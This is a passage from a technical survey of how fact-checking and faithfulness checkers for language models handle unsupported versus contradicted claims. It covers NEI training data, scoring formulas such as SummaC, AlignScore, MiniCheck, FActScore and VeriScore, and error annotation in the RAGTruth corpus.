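Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose language model from 2024, already handled hard NEI well. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 831 SciFact examples, changing only the evidence in the NEI examples from one training set to the next. The fine-tuned results below are averages over five runs.

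| Training | NEI-F1, placeholders | NEI-F1, hard NEI | Recall on 54 hard cases | F1 for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

The original model's recall of 0.963 is partly the result of answering NEI too often. Across the five SciFact tests, it chose NEI for 45 percent of the pairs (the correct share was 34.5 percent) and "refuted" for only 9 percent (the correct share was 22.6 percent). It therefore gave many contradicted claims too mild a verdict. After fine-tuning on the balanced mixture, the model's recall on the hard cases fell to 0.856, but its answers matched the correct shares almost exactly and its F1 for "refuted" rose from 0.532 to 0.795. The lower recall is worth accepting in a checker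 that has to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

Placeholder training almost eliminated the model's ability to recognise hard NEI. Anyone who fine-tunes a capable model on a dataset that marks missing evidence with an empty field could do similar damage without noticing, because the model would score perfectly on a matching test set.

This experiment used a fixed amount of training data, so it also compares the two good mixtures more fairly. The hard mixture did slightly better on hard NEI and the balanced one slightly better on placeholders. Easy examples seem useful mainly for recognising easy cases, which a deployed checker also has to do when a search finds nothing.

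### What a single NEI score hides

Suppose a benchmark takes half of its NEI examples from placeholders and half from retrieval misses. The DeBERTa model trained on placeholders would recognise all of the first half and none of the second, and would never answer NEI wrongly. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5, for an NEI-F1 of 0.67. The model trained on retrieval misses scored 0.725 on placeholders and 0.675 on retrieval misses, so its overall score would be similar, even though the placeholder model has learned nothing about related evidence. If placeholders made up 90 percent of the NEI examples, the placeholder model would score 0.95, well above the other model.

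A model can also score perfectly on NEI and still do poorly on the other labels. After placeholder training, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on the placeholder test was 0.684, so its average F1 on supported and refuted claims was only about 0.53.

Testing the same claim twice is more informative. Qiu and colleagues tested each of the 114 claims once with its decisive evidence and once with the insufficient sentences from the same document, and counted a success only if the model gave the right verdict both times. Qwen succeeded on 53.5 percent of the claims before fine-tuning, 12.6 percent after training on placeholders and 65.4 percent after training on the balanced mixture. A model can't raise this score by answering NEI more often, because it would then fail whenever the evidence was decisive.

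### Deleting part of the evidence

Another way to make hard NEI examples is to remove information from sufficient evidence. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted whole sentences or optional phrases, such as adverbs, dates and subordinate clauses, so that the remaining text still read naturally. In one example, the claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. With "heavily" deleted, the evidence shows that he revised the screenplay but not how much.

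Some deletions make no difference, because the missing words were irrelevant or repeated elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 3,000 shortened texts from three datasets: FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They also tested three older language models, using only claims that all three had labelled correctly before the deletion. They selected 1,000 cases in which all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, and people judged it insufficient in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, and people agreed in 972. The models detected 63 percent of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21 percent of those left by deleted adverbs.

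The 972 cases suggested an inexpensive way to make training data. When training one model, Atanasova and colleagues added a shortened text as an NEI example only if the other two models classified it as insufficient. They also chose a distracting sentence from the same document, the one that shared the most words with the claim. They added it to the full evidence without changing the label, and used it on its own as an NEI example. Because the sentence appeared with more than one label, a model couldn't use its presence to predict NEI.

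Training on these examples raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 on the FEVER part of the human-judged test from 59.1 to 69.6 percent and slightly raised its score on FEVER's ordinary test set. The benefit partly carried over to examples made by replacing the evidence with similar-looking evidence for a different claim. On these, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 81.9 to 94.7 percent for FEVER, but the accuracy of ALBERT, another of the three models, fell from 80.7 to 75.7 percent for VitaminC.

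Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, REAL, trains a model on each claim twice, once with the full text and the correct verdict, and once without the decisive sentences and with NEI as the verdict. To test the result, they removed whatever sentences the model had cited and asked again. They measured the relative loss of accuracy:

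immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after removal / accuracy before removal)

Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.75 percent on FEVER after standard fine-tuning and 99.06 percent after REAL. This means the standard model still gave its original verdict for about 86 percent of the claims after the evidence it had cited was removed, while the REAL model did so for about 1 percent.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Deng and colleagues left out claims that were originally NEI, so standard fine-tuning never showed the model an NEI example. Before any fine-tuning, the same model had scored 43.79 percent. REAL also used deletion in both training and testing, which helps the model in the same way that training on placeholders helps a model tested on placeholders. Sensitivity stayed above 92 percent on three other datasets, so the model can detect deletions in unfamiliar subjects, but this doesn't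 show that it would recognise a retrieval miss.

Deletion can also produce wrongly labelled examples, because annotators usually mark enough evidence to justify a verdict, not every sentence that would justify it. If another decisive sentence remains, the example teaches the model to reject good evidence. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for additional evidence and removed any sentence that most of them identified. Without this step, the model's F1 for selecting the right evidence on Climate-FEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change, fell from 66.7 to 41.3 percent.

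### What a good training set should contain

The most useful ingredient is contrastive data like VitaminC's, in which the sources for a claim differ in little except the fact that matters. For the claim "has WiFi", a set of restaurant records might look like this:

| Record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| closes 22:00; WiFi: yes; parking: null | supported |
| closes 22:00; WiFi: no; parking: null | contradicted |
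| closes 22:00; WiFi: null; parking: yes | unsupported |
| closes 22:00; parking: yes; terrace: null | unsupported |

Every record has one null field, so a model can't infer the verdict from the word "null" and has to check which field is empty. The last record has no WiFi field, so the model can't just look for "WiFi: null" either. Adding the claim "has no WiFi" would reverse the first two verdicts and leave the others unchanged, so the model couldn't rely on the wording of the claim.

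For prose, the insufficient evidence should match the decisive evidence in length, number of sentences, source and word overlap with the claim. An evidence-only baseline is an easy way to check for remaining clues. The set should include examples made with several recipes, and most should resemble the checker's inputs in use. For example, a checker for retrieved web pages needs many retrieval misses, and a checker for claims that combine several facts needs examples with one fact missing. The set should also include a few empty or irrelevant sources, because these occur in practice too. People should check at least a sample of the hard examples, since more than a tenth of the SciFact candidates had the wrong label.

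Qiu and colleagues recommend recording the recipe for every NEI example and reporting the score for each recipe, including the worst, along with the rates of false support and false refutation. It would also make sense to reserve one recipe for testing, because a good score on it would be less likely to come from a shortcut the model learned in training.

The evidence that placeholders are harmful is strong, but the evidence for the best mixture is weaker. The model trained on placeholders got none of the 54 hard cases right. Its true recall could still be as high as 6.6 percent, but that would hardly change the conclusion. However, 54 cases are too few to compare different kinds of hard NEI or to separate good mixtures that differ only slightly. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned only one general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so larger and newer models may behave differently. Most of their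 results also come from biomedical abstracts. In smaller tests on FEVER and HoVer, training on placeholders again gave an NEI-F1 of 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on related evidence, but nobody had checked those hard examples by hand.

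## How faithfulness checkers turn three labels into one score

An NLI model assigns each pair of texts three probabilities, one per label, that add up to one. A faithfulness checker built on such a model has to combine many of these triples into a single score for a summary or an answer. Most checkers use only the probability of entailment, so a contradicted claim and an unsupported one can lower the score by the same amount.

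### From sentence pairs to a score

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, describe a checker that works in five steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences, which serve as the claims.
2. Split the source into passages, which are also single sentences by default.
3. Run an NLI model on every pair of source sentence and summary sentence, and keep the entailment probability.
4. Find the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and average these maxima over the summary.
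5. Compare the average with a threshold. A summary above the threshold counts as consistent with its source.

If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then:

SummaC score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Their worked example has four source sentences and three summary sentences:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
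| Source 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.67. Without the third summary sentence it would be 0.985.

The 0.04 means that the model found no source sentence that establishes the third summary sentence, but it doesn't show whether the source contradicts that sentence or just fails to support it. Suppose the probabilities for the best pair were 0.04 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.95 for neutral, and the other pairs were neutral too. The summary sentence would then be unsupported. If the best pair instead had 0.95 for contradiction and 0.01 for neutral, the summary sentence would be contradicted. The score is 0.67 in both cases because the formula uses only the entailment probabilities.

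Averaging also makes a single unsupported sentence easy to miss. A score of 0.67 would pass a threshold of 0.5. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence summary scored 0.98 and the last scored 0.04, the average would still be 0.89. Using the lowest of the maxima instead would fit the definition better, since one unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent. But when Laban and colleagues tried this, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1 to 68.8 percent, probably because a single mistake by the NLI model can then fail a consistent summary. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50 percent.)

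A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. It counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 ranges of entailment probability and learns a weight for each range. It reached 74.4 percent on a benchmark of six summarization datasets. The best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the source and the summary, reached 69.4 percent.

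### Why earlier attempts failed

NLI models had done badly at this task before. Falke and colleagues found in 2019 that using an NLI model to choose among candidate summaries could increase the number of errors. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI and used it to compare summary sentences with whole news articles. The model's balanced accuracy was 51.5 percent, and a version trained on FEVER scored 52.1 percent.

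Laban and colleagues blame a mismatch in length, because NLI datasets mostly pair single sentences, while a news article may have fifty. When an NLI model read the whole source and the whole summary from their example at once, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91, even though the source does not entail the summary's third sentence.

Their experiments support this explanation only for some models. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 56.4 percent when it compared whole texts and 71.2 percent when it compared each summary sentence with two source sentences at a time. But length hardly mattered for a model trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, which scored 72.1 percent on whole texts and 72.5 percent on the smaller pieces.

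Length also doesn't explain the result from Falke and colleagues, who compared single sentences. Laban and colleagues attribute that failure to the older NLI models used. Kryściński and colleagues used whole articles, but they removed every neutral example from MultiNLI and FEVER before training, so their models had to classify each sentence as either entailed or contradicted. Judging from the published scores, the MultiNLI version caught only about one in twenty of the inconsistent sentences. On the same test set, Laban and colleagues ran a MultiNLI model that kept all three labels, again on whole texts, and it scored 61.3 percent. That model was also stronger and had a tuned threshold, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing label caused the failure. Still, a model trained without neutral examples is poorly prepared to detect details that the source doesn't contain.

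### Using the other two probabilities

Laban and colleagues also tested whether SummaC-Conv improves when it is given the neutral and contradiction probabilities. They tried every combination with three NLI models, one of which was trained on ANLI, a dataset of examples written to fool NLI models. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

| Probabilities used | MultiNLI + VitaminC | ANLI | MultiNLI |
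|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Neutral | 71.2 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Contradiction | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Entailment and neutral | 73.1 | 69.6 | 72.6 |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Neutral and contradiction | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| All three | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

Adding contradiction to entailment slightly helped two of the models and slightly hurt the best one. The benchmark labels every summary either consistent or inconsistent, so this experiment can only show whether the extra probabilities help find faults. They might still help tell one kind of fault from the other.

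The weak results from using the neutral probability alone illustrate the difference. That probability is low when a source sentence either supports or contradicts the claim. Only an unsupported claim should score as neutral against every source sentence. The neutral probability is therefore well suited to separating unsupported claims from the rest, but it can't separate supported claims from contradicted ones, and the benchmark requires both distinctions.

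The training data for SummaC-Conv also made the neutral label less useful. The data came from Kryściński and colleagues, whose method for creating inconsistent claims produces few that are merely unsupported.

### What other checkers do with neutral

Kryściński and colleagues created those data to train their own checker, FactCC. They took sentences from news articles and used some unchanged, or paraphrased by translating them into another language and back, as consistent claims. To make inconsistent claims, they negated a sentence or swapped a name, number or pronoun. This gave them about a million examples without any human labelling. FactCC is a BERT model that reads the whole article with one summary sentence and chooses between two labels:

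FactCC score = P(consistent | article, sentence)

FactCC scored 74.2 percent on the test set where the MultiNLI version had scored 51.5. However, the replacement names and numbers always came from the same article, so FactCC's training data contained many distorted details but no invented ones, such as a date for an event that the article doesn't date. This may be one reason why a version of FactCC tested by Laban and colleagues scored 75.9 percent on its own test set but 57.6 percent on the summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, which often contain material from outside the article.

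AlignScore, a checker from 2023, keeps the neutral label in its model but not in its score. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works. Its model learned from 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. One of its outputs gives probabilities for "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral". To check a text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text into *N* sentences, then uses only the first of these probabilities:

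AlignScore = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ P(aligned | chunk *i*, sentence *j*)

This is SummaC's formula with larger passages and a different model. A low score doesn't always mean that a claim is unsupported or contradicted. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the source gives the height of some mountains as "2,000 ft". A claim with the same figure scores 0.98, but the same claim without the comma scores 0.02.

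Wang and colleagues built a successor, LIM-RA, that converts all its training labels to the three-way scheme. Many of the datasets had only two labels, and in most cases they recoded the negative one as "contradiction". In a dataset of sentence pairs rated for similarity from 0 to 1, they labelled pairs rated below 0.3 as contradictions and pairs rated from 0.3 up to 0.45 as neutral, meaning a lack of evidence. Two sentences on unrelated subjects would have a very low rating, so they would be labelled a contradiction when they should be neutral. This has little effect on LIM-RA's score, which uses only the probability of "aligned". But anyone who used its contradiction probability to find contradicted claims would be relying on badly labelled data.

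*MiniCheck* (2024) drops the distinction entirely. Its model *M* returns 1 if a document *D* supports a claim *c* and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.5 on the underlying score. If there are several documents, one that supports the claim is enough:

verdict(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

MiniCheck's training data include 21,000 ANLI examples, with "neutral" and "contradiction" both relabeled "unsupported", and 14,000 synthetic examples. For some of the synthetic examples, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that together supported a claim, then a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a document that no longer supported the claim, which is close to the "missing hop" recipe for hard NEI. FactCC and MiniCheck return the same kind of negative verdict, although FactCC learned it mainly from altered details, whereas the negative examples in MiniCheck's synthetic data mainly involve missing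 information.

| Checker | Compares each summary or answer sentence with | Labels in the model | What happens to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | single source sentences | three | the score leaves it out |
| FactCC | the whole article | two | the training data have no such label |
| AlignScore | chunks of about 350 tokens | three | the score leaves it out |
| MiniCheck | whole documents | two | merged with contradiction before training |

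*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent. GPT-4 scored 75.3 percent but cost more than 400 times as much. AlignScore scored 70.4 percent, and the simpler version of SummaC scored 67.9 percent. In these averages, a missed contradiction counts the same as a missed unsupported claim.

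### Counting supported claims in long answers

For longer texts, researchers often report the share of claims that a source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this idea to biographies written by language models. They split each biography *y* into a set *A* of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia:

FActScore(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that Wikipedia supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

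A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each response that are supported, averaged over the prompts it answers. Responses have to be split into individual facts because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, notes that smaller units also avoid subjective labels for partial support.

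Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The first assumption rules out borderline claims and the third rules out conflicting evidence, which are two of the main difficulties with a three-way verdict.

The FActScore annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that were unrelated to the prompt or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. The published percentages show that the score's denominator included these facts. For PerplexityAI, an assistant that uses web search, 64.9 percent of the labels were "supported", 11.1 percent "not supported" and 14.8 percent "irrelevant". The rest were refusals to answer. Its FActScore was 71.5 percent, but would have been about 85 percent without the irrelevant facts. More than half of its apparent errors were therefore irrelevant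 facts, which were neither contradicted nor unsupported in the usual sense.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extended the method to other kinds of answers. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. It enters each claim into Google and has a language model compare the claim with up to ten search results. Because a model could get a perfect share by making one safe claim, VeriScore also rewards length. If *S* of a response's *n* claims are supported, and *K* is the median number of claims for that type of task, then:

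- precision *P* = *S* / *n*
- recall *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1
- score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

Suppose a response makes ten claims, eight of which are supported, and *K* is ten. Precision, recall and the score are all 0.8. Deleting one of the other two claims raises precision to 0.89 and the score to 0.84. The gain is the same whether the search results contradicted the deleted claim or didn't mention it, which matters when the score is used as a training reward.

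*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, also divides claims only into supported and unsupported.

### Should the two faults share a label?

There is a good argument for merging the labels when checking summaries. A summary should add nothing to its source, so an editor has to fix or remove unsupported and contradicted sentences alike. Laban and colleagues count even accurate additions as inconsistent, citing the finding by Maynez and colleagues that most of what summarizers added was wrong.

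Another argument is that contradictions are too rare to justify their own label. *MiniCheck* gives this reason, and so do Song and colleagues, whose annotators compared 320 claims with search results. They found 176 claims supported, 135 inconclusive and 9 contradicted, which is too few contradictions to train or test a checker on.

Contradictions were more common in a sample from Min and colleagues, who examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that their annotators had marked as not supported. Thirteen of the 30 (43 percent) conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia, compared with 9 of 144 failures (6 percent) for Song and colleagues. Both samples are small and the texts differ, but the sources probably explain much of the gap. A full Wikipedia page has many more details for a claim to conflict with than a few lines from a search result.

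Merging labels can also hide a decision about how to interpret missing information. Another seven of the 30 errors were what Min and colleagues call page-level contradictions, which they often identified because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. In one, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but the film's page doesn't mention Faye and Faye's page doesn't mention the film. In another, it claimed that an actor had donated to charities, but the actor's page mentions no donations. Both verdicts rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever a source omits as false. This is fairly reasonable for a notable film role but much less so for charitable donations, which an encyclopedia could easily omit. FActScore is the same whether such claims are labeled contradicted or unsupported, so calculating it doesn't require deciding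 which label is right.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label also leaves annotators with the most difficult judgments, which are between neutral and entailment. In the pair about hospital beds, for example, they would still have to decide whether the added "said the report" makes the claim unsupported.

Merging the labels does the most harm when answers can legitimately contain more than the retrieved sources. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check, and one was confirmed by the full text of a web page but not by its search snippet. More searching on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. They concluded that it's hard to tell whether such claims are hallucinated. VeriScore nevertheless penalises them as much as proven errors.

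A compromise is to ask the checker for three labels and merge them only when calculating the score. Song and colleagues tried this with four language models from 2024 on their 320 claims. GPT-4o's overall F1 rose from 0.813 to 0.841, while the other three models lost between 0.010 and 0.017. Claude 3 Opus lost more on claims that were not supported, where its F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.681. So the extra label can make a checker worse at the two-way task. It still seems worth using for anyone who will act on individual verdicts, because a merged label doesn't show whether to correct a claim or look for another source.

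### Combining passages under three labels

Taking the maximum works well for support, because if one passage establishes a claim, it doesn't matter how many others are irrelevant. It works less well for contradiction, because irrelevant passages can produce false contradictions and the maximum picks the highest-scoring one. Every added passage raises that risk. Averaging can instead hide a real contradiction. The articles in FactCC's test set average 33 sentences, so one clear contradiction would give an average of only 0.03 if the other sentences scored near zero.

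Splitting the source into sentences can also make a checker miss evidence. Suppose a restaurant's page contains the sentences "The bar closes at 22:00" and "The kitchen closes an hour before the bar". Together they support the claim that the kitchen closes at 21:00 and contradict the claim that it closes at 22:00. Neither sentence settles either claim alone, so a checker that compares each claim with one sentence at a time should find both unsupported. Kryściński and colleagues used whole articles partly for this reason.

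Passages may also disagree with one another. With separate results for support and contradiction, there are four possibilities:

| Some passage supports the claim | Some passage contradicts it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | supported |
| no | yes | contradicted |
| no | no | unsupported |
| yes | yes | conflicting evidence |

Song and colleagues define a version of this scheme for claims with several parts, such as an event, its date and its place:

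- A claim is supported if every part has at least one search result that supports it and none that contradicts it.
- It is contradicted if some part has a result that contradicts it and none that supports it.
- It is inconclusive if some part has neither kind of result, or if some part has both.

Results conflicted for only 7 of the 320 claims. Under this scheme, one irrelevant result that seems to contradict a claim can make the verdict "contradicted" if the claim has no support, but only inconclusive if it has good support.

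The definitions overlap, though. Suppose the claim is "The restaurant closes at 21:00 and has WiFi", and the search results give a closing time of 22:00 but don't mention WiFi. The first part makes the claim contradicted and the second makes it inconclusive. "Contradicted" should take priority, because a claim with two parts is false if either part is false. The overlap doesn't affect VeriScore, which merges the two verdicts, but anyone who wants to report all three verdicts separately has to add this rule.

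A three-way checker therefore needs to do more than take the maximum score for each label. It should first identify the passages about the same thing as the claim, then count contradictions only from those passages and report conflicts separately. Reading the relevant passages together would also let it combine facts from different sentences.

### Scoring an answer without splitting it

*MiniCheck* tested whether two-way verdicts improve when a checker splits each sentence into atomic facts and approves it only if the source supports all of them. On LLM-AggreFact, splitting raised accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but lowered it by 1.4 for the best MiniCheck model and 3.3 for SummaC-Conv. Splitting therefore brings little benefit for a two-way verdict on a single sentence, and it multiplied the cost by two to four.

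It matters much more for a three-way verdict on a whole answer. The source supports the answer only if it supports every claim, and contradicts the answer if it contradicts any claim. Every other answer is unsupported. Suppose each claim independently has an 80 percent chance of being supported, an 18 percent chance of being unsupported and a 2 percent chance of being contradicted. The verdict on the whole answer then depends heavily on the number of claims:

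| Claims in the answer | Supported, % | Unsupported, % | Contradicted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 33 | 58 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 71 | 18 |

The claims are equally accurate in every row, but a reader who saw only the last row might think the model rarely wrote anything its source supported.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored whole answers this way in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*. They took 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and had a language model summarise the replies to each. Four open models then answered the questions, and an NLI model trained on MultiNLI compared each complete answer with the complete summary. Depending on which model wrote the answers, the NLI model labelled 86 to 90 percent of the pairs neutral, 3 to 9 percent entailment and 4 to 7 percent contradiction.

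A true paraphrase of the summary would be entailed by it, although Krishnappa and colleagues consider the high neutral rate consistent with paraphrasing. Many of the neutral verdicts are probably correct, because the questions are open-ended. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named Amelia Earhart's disappearance. The summary of the replies listed the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle, among others. The answer is reasonable, but the summary neither supports nor contradicts it, and splitting the answer into claims wouldn't change that.

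Splitting other answers would give a more useful result. A model answered a question about relationships by advising people to communicate openly and honestly, to know when to listen without responding, and to accept each other's flaws. The summary includes only the advice about communication. A checker that split the answer could mark that advice as supported and the rest as unsupported, whereas the strict label for the whole answer is neutral. Even answers under 50 words, the limit set in the prompt, can contain claims that deserve different labels. Krishnappa and colleagues didn't repeat the test with split answers, so it's unclear how many of the answers labeled neutral contain supported claims.

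## How well checkers and LLM judges tell the two errors apart

A checker can approve a faulty claim or reject it under the wrong label, for example by calling a contradicted claim unsupported. Measuring either mistake requires real model output in which people have marked each error and its type. RAGTruth is a popular corpus of this kind.

### How RAGTruth labels errors

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six language models of 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from database records and customer reviews. Annotators marked every stretch of text, or span, that the source didn't back. They labelled each span "conflict" (contradicted) or "baseless" (unsupported), and "evident" or "subtle". These examples are shortened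 from the corpus:

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | reservations: false | The restaurant takes reservations. |
| Subtle conflict | A customer writes that the place is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless | takeout: true | Customers can get takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless | A customer praises the happy hour. | Happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 pm. |

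Under the strict definitions, the claim about a crowded area is unsupported, because a restaurant can be full in any kind of neighbourhood. Niu and colleagues count it as a conflict because they define subtle conflicts more broadly, as departures from the source that change its meaning. It's also hard to see why an invented timetable counts as subtle and an invented delivery service as evident, so results for the four types are best read as approximate.

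Two annotators labelled each response, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8 percent of responses but only 78.8 percent of spans. Errors appeared in 43.1 percent of all responses and in 68.6 percent of the venue descriptions. Baseless content was much more common than conflicting content, especially in answers to questions.

These counts depend on how one interprets an empty field. One of the corpus's tags marks every baseless span that results from reading a null field as "no". It applies to 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's venue descriptions, but to only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. On a closed-world reading, where null does mean "no", those statements would be correct, which would leave GPT-4 with 145 errors and GPT-3.5 with 315.

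The other tag marks details that may be true although the source doesn't mention them, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards. Niu and colleagues still count these as errors because models often get such details wrong and may be relying on outdated knowledge. The tag covers 13.5 percent of all spans and 29 percent of spans in answers to questions. A judge that tends to approve claims it already believes would be most likely to miss these spans.

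### Errors the annotators missed

Later work found that the RAGTruth annotators had overlooked a great deal. One re-annotation of 408 responses, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated a larger set of 2,675 responses, including venue descriptions, and added 3,540 spans. In 676 of the responses, the original annotators had marked no error at all. The new spans fall into a few recurring kinds:

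| Kind of error | Share of new spans, % | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6 | Turkey is the easiest way into Syria. | Turkey is a common route to Syria. |
| Numerical or logical slip | 25.4 | An illness affected 100 people, including 5 crew. | It affected 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5 | A fraternity suing for defamation would have to establish damages. | The fraternity can't show financial harm. |
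| Prior knowledge | 8.1 | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe". | The plaintiff is "John Doe". |
| Other | 10.3 | | |

The wrong number and the wrong name contradict their sources, while most of the generalisations and inferences probably go beyond theirs. If so, most of the overlooked errors were unsupported claims, as were most of the errors already marked.

These new labels depend partly on an LLM, which compared its own judgments with the original annotations and flagged 1,546 responses where they differed. Two of the researchers then reviewed all the flagged responses but only 70 of the 1,129 unflagged ones. They found more than 98 percent of those 70 correctly labelled, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The researchers also report changing the annotations of 1,546 responses. Either they accepted every flag, which would suggest that they deferred to the LLM too readily, or one of the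 two descriptions is imprecise.

Missing labels make a good judge look worse than it is, because every correct flag on an unmarked error counts as a false alarm. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the errors in RAGTruth's test responses, it flagged 97.9 percent of the faulty ones, but only 46.9 percent of the responses it flagged were faulty according to the annotators. Some of the rest probably contained errors the annotators missed. But the judge also flagged far too many responses, at least among the venue descriptions, where its 100 percent recall and 64.3 percent precision were about what it would have scored by flagging every description.

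### Why conflicts can be harder to notice

Niu and colleagues reported recall for each type of error and found evident errors easier to detect than subtle ones. More recent detectors show a larger gap in detection between baseless content and conflict.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a detector on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT with 0.4 billion parameters. It hides one word of the response at a time and represents the gap as a vector **m**, computed from the source and the rest of the response. It then compares **m** with the vector **d**ⱼ of each word in the source:

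confidence = maxⱼ cos(**m**, **d**ⱼ)

The detector marks a word as an error if the model's confidence in it is below 0.68. Yamada and Arase trained the model to give high confidence to faithful text and low confidence to the spans that RAGTruth's annotators had marked. They tested it on the answers and summaries, but not the venue descriptions. The table gives recall in percent, measured in characters.

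| Type | Answers to questions | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless | 87.6 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| Subtle baseless | 91.2 | 37.7 | 82.9 |
| Evident conflict | 14.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Subtle conflict | none in the test set | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Yamada and Arase suggest that conflicts are hard to detect because the source contains closely related text, which raises the similarity between source and response. In one example, the source describes a pharmacists' association as opposing laws that would require or prohibit its members' participation in executions, but the response describes it as urging laws that prohibit participation. The detector matched "urged" with the source's "oppose" with a confidence of 0.787, well above the threshold.

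The method's design makes this worse. The detector hides the word it is judging, so its confidence depends on whether the source has something that fits the gap, not on whether that matches the hidden word. Suppose a record has "closes 22:00" and the response has "closes at 21:00". With "21:00" hidden, the rest of the phrase points to the record's closing time, so the confidence is high, and the method never compares the two times. If the response adds free parking and the record doesn't mention parking, no word in the record fits, and the confidence is low.

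The overall figures hide this weakness because conflicts are rare. They make up only about 7 percent of the erroneous characters in the test answers to questions, so the detector's recall on those answers was 82.7 percent even though it missed most of the conflicts. In the summaries, where conflicts make up about a third of the erroneous characters, recall was 38.0 percent. Precision was only slightly above 40 percent on both tasks, so the detector also raised many false alarms while achieving its high recall on baseless content.

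An NLI model processes the whole claim, so it can compare the two closing times, but it also did worse on conflicts in a study of 1,350 RAGTruth responses. In *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, Kaman (2026) divided each response into links, pairs of content words that are close together in a sentence's grammar. Kaman used a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI to score each link by how far the source failed to entail its sentence. The AUROC for separating faulty links from correct ones was 0.806 for subtle baseless content but 0.666 for evident conflicts.

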